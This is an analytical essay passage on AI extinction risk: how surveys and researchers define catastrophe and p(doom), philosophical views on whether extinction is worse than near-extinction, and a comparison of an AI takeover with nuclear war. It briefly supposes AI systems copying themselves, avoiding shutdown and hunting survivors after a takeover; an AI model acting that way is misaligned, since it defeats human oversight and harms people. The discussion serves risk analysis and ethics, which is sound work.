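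The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more than that of "extinction". In MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. An outcome could count as catastrophic in that survey if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the threshold is more than 800 million deaths.

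### What the public warnings meant

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of the leading US companies, signed a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". They said that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside other risks to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* describes the statement as a call to treat the threat as seriously as those two.

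The sentence doesn't define extinction or give its probability, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign. It also ranks the risks by priority rather than by death toll, so a signatory could think that a nuclear war would leave billions of people alive, or that it was much more likely than extinction from AI, and still want governments to work on both.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length. He was reporting what his colleagues thought possible, and he gave no probability. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN there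 is no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough. It also reports that he told the Wall Street Journal things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That is a different claim from extinction, because people can lose control of AI long before anyone dies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that AI "could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030. He said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

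Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, used a broader phrase. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. His phrase is close to the researcher survey's wording and could include a takeover that left people alive.

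In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said he was talking about "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath". He considers this the most likely outcome, which is a much stronger claim than Hubinger's.

Hubinger's figure is much higher than the tournament's because he disagrees about the risk, not because he defines extinction differently. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, and they would have counted a world with 4,000 survivors as extinction. Hubinger's figure is about ten times as high, for a more extreme outcome in a shorter time. He might be better informed, since he works with newer models, or more pessimistic than most experts.

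Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by the warnings but said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. That motive does not fit Coxon particularly well. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned some in OpenAI. His resignation was also not isolated, as Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable departures or joint statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023. The warnings therefore seem sincere, though the forecasts could still be wrong.

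Other critics objected to the forecasts themselves. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who wants testable claims, pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. Soares answered that he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and make its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not one that needs to take existing weapons. Eric Xing, the machine learning professor, called such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said laws need measurable evidence.

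Khlaaf and Xing are right that an argument about an AI that can do anything is very hard to test. A forecast of "more than 10%" is also hard to check, because it would not be wrong just because everyone was still alive in 2036, and extinction would leave nobody to check it. But people can test for some of the events that would lead up to extinction. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the events that would have changed both groups' minds most was a finding by METR or a similar organisation, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the Institute expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

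### Why p(doom) figures often cannot be compared

People who work on AI often express their fears as a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will lead to disaster. The figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions of "doom" can't fully explain a gap that wide, but they make it hard to tell how far most of the people in between disagree. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

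| Figure | Whose | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date |
| 20% | Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 |
| 10–25% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A "catastrophic outcome" | No date |
| 10% | Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in five years | 2100 |
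| Over 10% | Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 |

Lists of extinction estimates often include Amodei's figure, but Axios reports it as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", a much broader term. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease might qualify even if AI never acted on its own and most of humanity survived.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears in the same lists with a p(doom) of 46%. In 2023, he gave that figure as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in the same period at 20%, so his p(doom) would be less than half as high if the lists used that answer.

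Estimates also depend on what forecasters assume will happen first. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who responded, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. MIRI's figure of over 90% also rests on an assumption, that governments fail to act.

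Some people give different figures at different times. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 50%, while other lists have him at 10–20%. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety, so some guesses are better informed than others.

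A p(doom) is even less useful for judging whether people could recover. Someone who gives 20% might have in mind an AI that kills everyone, one that keeps billions of people alive but powerless, or one that causes a disaster from which the survivors could rebuild. To find out which, one would have to ask for the probability of a takeover, of anyone surviving it, and of the survivors ever regaining control.

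## Whether killing everyone is different in kind from killing almost everyone

A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 83 million alive. Some philosophers think that killing those 83 million as well would be far worse than killing the other eight billion, because humanity would then have no future. Others think that killing everyone would be worse than killing 99% only because 83 million more people would die. This disagreement partly determines how much it matters whether an AI would pursue the last survivors.

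### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to say the opposite.

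His reason is how much time humanity may have left. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take less than a second. A war would end this history if it killed everyone, but might only interrupt it if some people survived.

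If only deaths count, the majority is right that killing the first 99% of people is much worse than killing the rest. Out of 8.3 billion people, a war that kills 99% kills about 8.2 billion, and killing the rest adds only 83 million. But the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years (quoted in Torres, 2025, *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*). If the loss of each of those lives were as bad as a death today, killing the last 1% would be about 60,000 times as bad as killing the first 99%. If each loss were only a ten-thousandth as bad as a death today, killing the last 1% would still be about six times as bad.

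This calculation assumes that the 83 million survivors would recover. Let F be the number of future lives at stake and r the chance that the survivors recover, and suppose for simplicity that peace would secure the whole future and that a future without recovery is worth nothing. The losses are then

from peace to 99% dead: 8.2 billion + (1 − r) × F

from 99% to 100% dead: 83 million + r × F

When F is enormous, the loss from 99% killed to 100% is larger than the loss from 0% to 99% only if r is more than about a half. If r is 90%, it is about nine times as large, and if r is 10%, it is about one ninth as large. So someone could care about the future as much as Parfit did and still disagree with him about which loss is larger, because they doubted that civilisation would recover.

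Parfit points out that people with very different values could share his view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all future happy lives. Others care less about that sum than about science, art and progress towards a just world, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would regret losing the highest achievements in these areas, which probably lie in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Coghlan, in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*, finds this focus too parochial and extends the argument to everything people create and discover. Artists as good as Bach might still be born, even if nobody ever surpasses him.

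### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres calls the process of dying out "Going Extinct" and the condition that follows it "Being Extinct". Two people might agree that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would be bad, one because eight billion people would suffer and die, and the other mainly because nobody would live afterwards.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups, according to what they imply about Being Extinct:

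| View | Killing the last 1% after 99% have died | Everyone freely decides not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Further-loss | Much worse than the deaths alone | Very bad |
| Equivalence | Worse by 83 million deaths | Not bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible for the victims, but the empty world afterwards is an improvement | Better than humanity continuing |

A case in which nobody dies early separates these views most clearly. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), published posthumously, Parfit imagines that people could live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Anyone who thinks this would be a great loss, as Parfit does, must think there is something bad about Being Extinct.

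### Whether the lost future counts

The simplest further-loss view is that the world is better the more happy people it contains. One objection is that this leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If enough extra people can always make up for lower happiness, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living.

The view also gives the future more weight than almost everything else. On Sagan's figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million future lives on average, and so be worth more than saving 400 million people today for certain. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term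 future. Many people would reject the premise rather than accept this conclusion.

Other further-loss views don't depend on adding up happiness. *Unfinished Business* develops an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. On this view, the loss does not grow with each person who might have lived, but the reason to continue would end once the business was done. Some philosophers value the existence of humanity itself, in addition to the welfare of future people. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against doing so.

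People have used further-loss arguments to choose between catastrophes. During the Cold War, the philosopher McMahan (1986) set out an argument that nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination if future generations were counted. It rested on the assumption that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance. The same assumption would make extinction much worse than an AI takeover that left people alive, if their descendants' lives were worth living.

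### Whether anyone can lose by never existing

Equivalence theorists think that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. In their view, dying early harms the person who dies, but people who never exist don't miss out on anything.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose definition of humanity includes bodies and culture, reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only they give an actual person grounds for complaint. If we decide not to create someone, that person never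 exists to be harmed by the decision.

Parfit's objection to this kind of reasoning starts with a much smaller decision. A woman he calls Clare knows that if she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, nobody is worse off, because the child who dies at forty will probably have had a good life and would otherwise never have existed. So an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anyone.

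This is a strong objection to the principle that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. But it doesn't establish that extinction is a further loss, because Clare will have a child either way. One can think that whoever lives should live well without thinking there is any reason to make sure somebody lives. Parfit says that choices affecting how many people exist raise the hardest questions.

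Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer Finneron-Burns more directly with an idea from Parfit's last paper. They argue that existing can be good for a person even if it isn't better for them than never existing. Most people think that if a child would live in constant pain, that is a reason not to conceive them. By the same reasoning, the happiness a child would have could be a reason to conceive them.

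Finneron-Burns replies to some versions of this argument that nearly everything people do prevents some possible person from being born, so if each of them had a full complaint, almost nothing would be permissible. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims need not be as strong as existing people's. That seems reasonable, but it would not give a contractualist Parfit's enormous gap between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. Scanlon's theory compares individuals' objections without adding them together, so 500 trillion weak claims would not outweigh one strong claim.

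### Whether extinction could be an improvement

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no people. Nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about, and most would prefer people to stop having children.

The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known defender of this view, argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would therefore have an advantage over ours and no disadvantage. Taken strictly, this implies that creating a person harms them even if their only pain in eighty happy years is one toothache, which is hard to believe.

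A more modest argument is that the world as it is contains too much suffering. Parfit thinks this was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but he replies that our successors would be able to prevent most of it. That doesn't show that they would. The pessimists would have a better case if the only people left were living in permanent misery under a hostile AI.

### What it would be like to live through the end

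A key idea in Torres's article is that catastrophes that cause extinction differ from others "in kind, not just degree". People who agree with Parfit think a catastrophe becomes far worse when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think it gets no worse after that, because there is nobody left to harm.

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, and has written elsewhere that equivalence theorists see only a difference of degree. But Torres argues that people who knew humanity was ending would suffer in ways that people in other disasters do not. The common reassurance in hard times, that it isn't the end of the world, would be false. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes the loneliness of a man who survives a pandemic that has killed everyone else. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would become despondent if they knew extinction was close, and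 would stop caring about much of what makes their lives worthwhile.

These positions are compatible because the despair is part of Going Extinct. Living people feel it, so an equivalence theorist can count it without giving weight to what happens after they are gone. The despair makes the end of humanity a different kind of experience, but for the equivalence theorist the badness of that end still consists of suffering and early death.

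However, the despair depends on what people believe. A catastrophe that killed everyone instantly and without warning would cause none, but people starving in a nuclear winter might feel all of it, even if others survived elsewhere and humanity recovered.

### What people say when researchers ask them

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people would think. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked them as no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

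In the study, 1,251 British participants each answered one of five versions of the question, assigned at random. The plain version contained only the three outcomes. In the second, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the third, it made people sterile but killed nobody. The fourth added an instruction to remember the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover if some people survived. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it went extinct.

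They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
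| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think that participants who saw the plain version focused on the victims and neglected the future. The zebra and sterilisation versions support this explanation because they involved fewer human deaths, though the sterilisation effect was not statistically significant in the American sample.

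The results for the long-term reminder and the utopian future are harder to interpret because both versions not only drew attention to the future but also gave people information about recovery. The reminder said that recovery was possible, and the utopian version said that it happened. The plain version said neither. As the formula above shows, someone who expects the survivors to fail should find the gap between no catastrophe and 80% larger, however much they care about the future. The result may therefore have changed partly because some people were more optimistic about recovery, rather than more concerned about future generations. An experiment could separate the two by telling everyone that the survivors would recover and varying only the reminder.

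The design also left out participants who ranked the outcomes differently, including any who thought an empty world would be better than one in which 80% had died. This excluded 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students in the plain version. Only 28 people in the group focused on existential risk answered the plain version's final question, and the group's members had chosen to work on or support the cause. It is unclear from their answers whether they joined because they already agreed with Parfit or came to agree with him afterwards.

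In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. So the public seems undecided about the premise behind the simplest further-loss view, even though 78% of the same participants said extinction would be bad.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in later surveys in the United States and China, but did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The Americans' main reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of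 those who died. The first two are further-loss reasons, so people consider the future when a researcher offers it as a reason.

Survey participants don't treat preventing extinction as overwhelmingly important. In one survey, Americans ranked it as a lower priority than healthcare, education, law and order, poverty, and homelessness. In another, the median participant thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century, but that the chance would need to be 30% for preventing it to be society's highest priority. Someone who counted 500 trillion future lives equally with present ones would set a far lower threshold.

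Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's views by first asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. Training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change the ranking either. People may care more about those who are suffering now, a possibility the researchers did not examine closely. These results suggest that most people don't reason about extinction as Parfit did, though they don't show which view of extinction is correct.

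### Comparing AI with nuclear war

Suppose that a nuclear war and an AI takeover each killed everyone, and that the AI was not a worthy successor. A further-loss theorist would count the same lost future in both cases. An equivalence theorist would compare how much people suffered, and might consider a slow famine after the war worse than a quick attack by machines. A pro-extinctionist would regret the deaths in both cases but prefer the empty world that resulted. None of them would judge one extinction worse merely because an AI caused it.

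The cause matters much more if the catastrophe kills 99% of people at first. The soot from a nuclear war settles, whereas an AI might keep acting against the survivors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survivors would have a 90% chance of recovering from the war and a 2% chance of recovering from the takeover. Using Sagan's 500 trillion future lives, and again giving no value to a future without recovery, the expected losses of future lives are:

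| Catastrophe | Lost when 99% die | Lost if the last 1% die too |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 50 trillion | 450 trillion |
| AI takeover | 490 trillion | 10 trillion |

Parfit's gap between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is therefore large for the nuclear war and small for the takeover. Keeping the last 1% alive after the war would save most of the future, but after the takeover most of it would already be gone. A person who accepted these numbers should put more effort into preventing the takeover than into helping people hide from it. Someone who also valued the lives of people who never recovered would see less difference between the two cases, especially if those lives were happy.

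An equivalence theorist would find the two catastrophes much more alike. Suppose the last 83 million people had a 1% chance of all dying after the war and a 50% chance after the takeover. The expected number of further deaths would be 830,000 after the war and about 41 million after the takeover. Each catastrophe would already have killed 8.2 billion people, so the takeover would be only about 0.5% worse. The equivalence theorist would also count the fear of the people in hiding and the deaths of any children they had, but not the trillions of people who would never be born. The claim that an AI would still be there is therefore a strong reason to consider a takeover worse than nuclear war for people who value the long-term future, but a weak one for people who count only harm to those who actually live.

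If an AI deliberately killed everyone, that might also be wrong in a way that a famine is not. Many people think murder is worse than an accident with the same number of victims. But an AI that cannot understand or act on moral reasons may be no more capable of murder than an asteroid is. In that case, the people who built it or failed to stop it would be to blame, as leaders who start a nuclear war can be. Blame for either catastrophe would depend on what those people knew and intended, but each victim would lose just as much.
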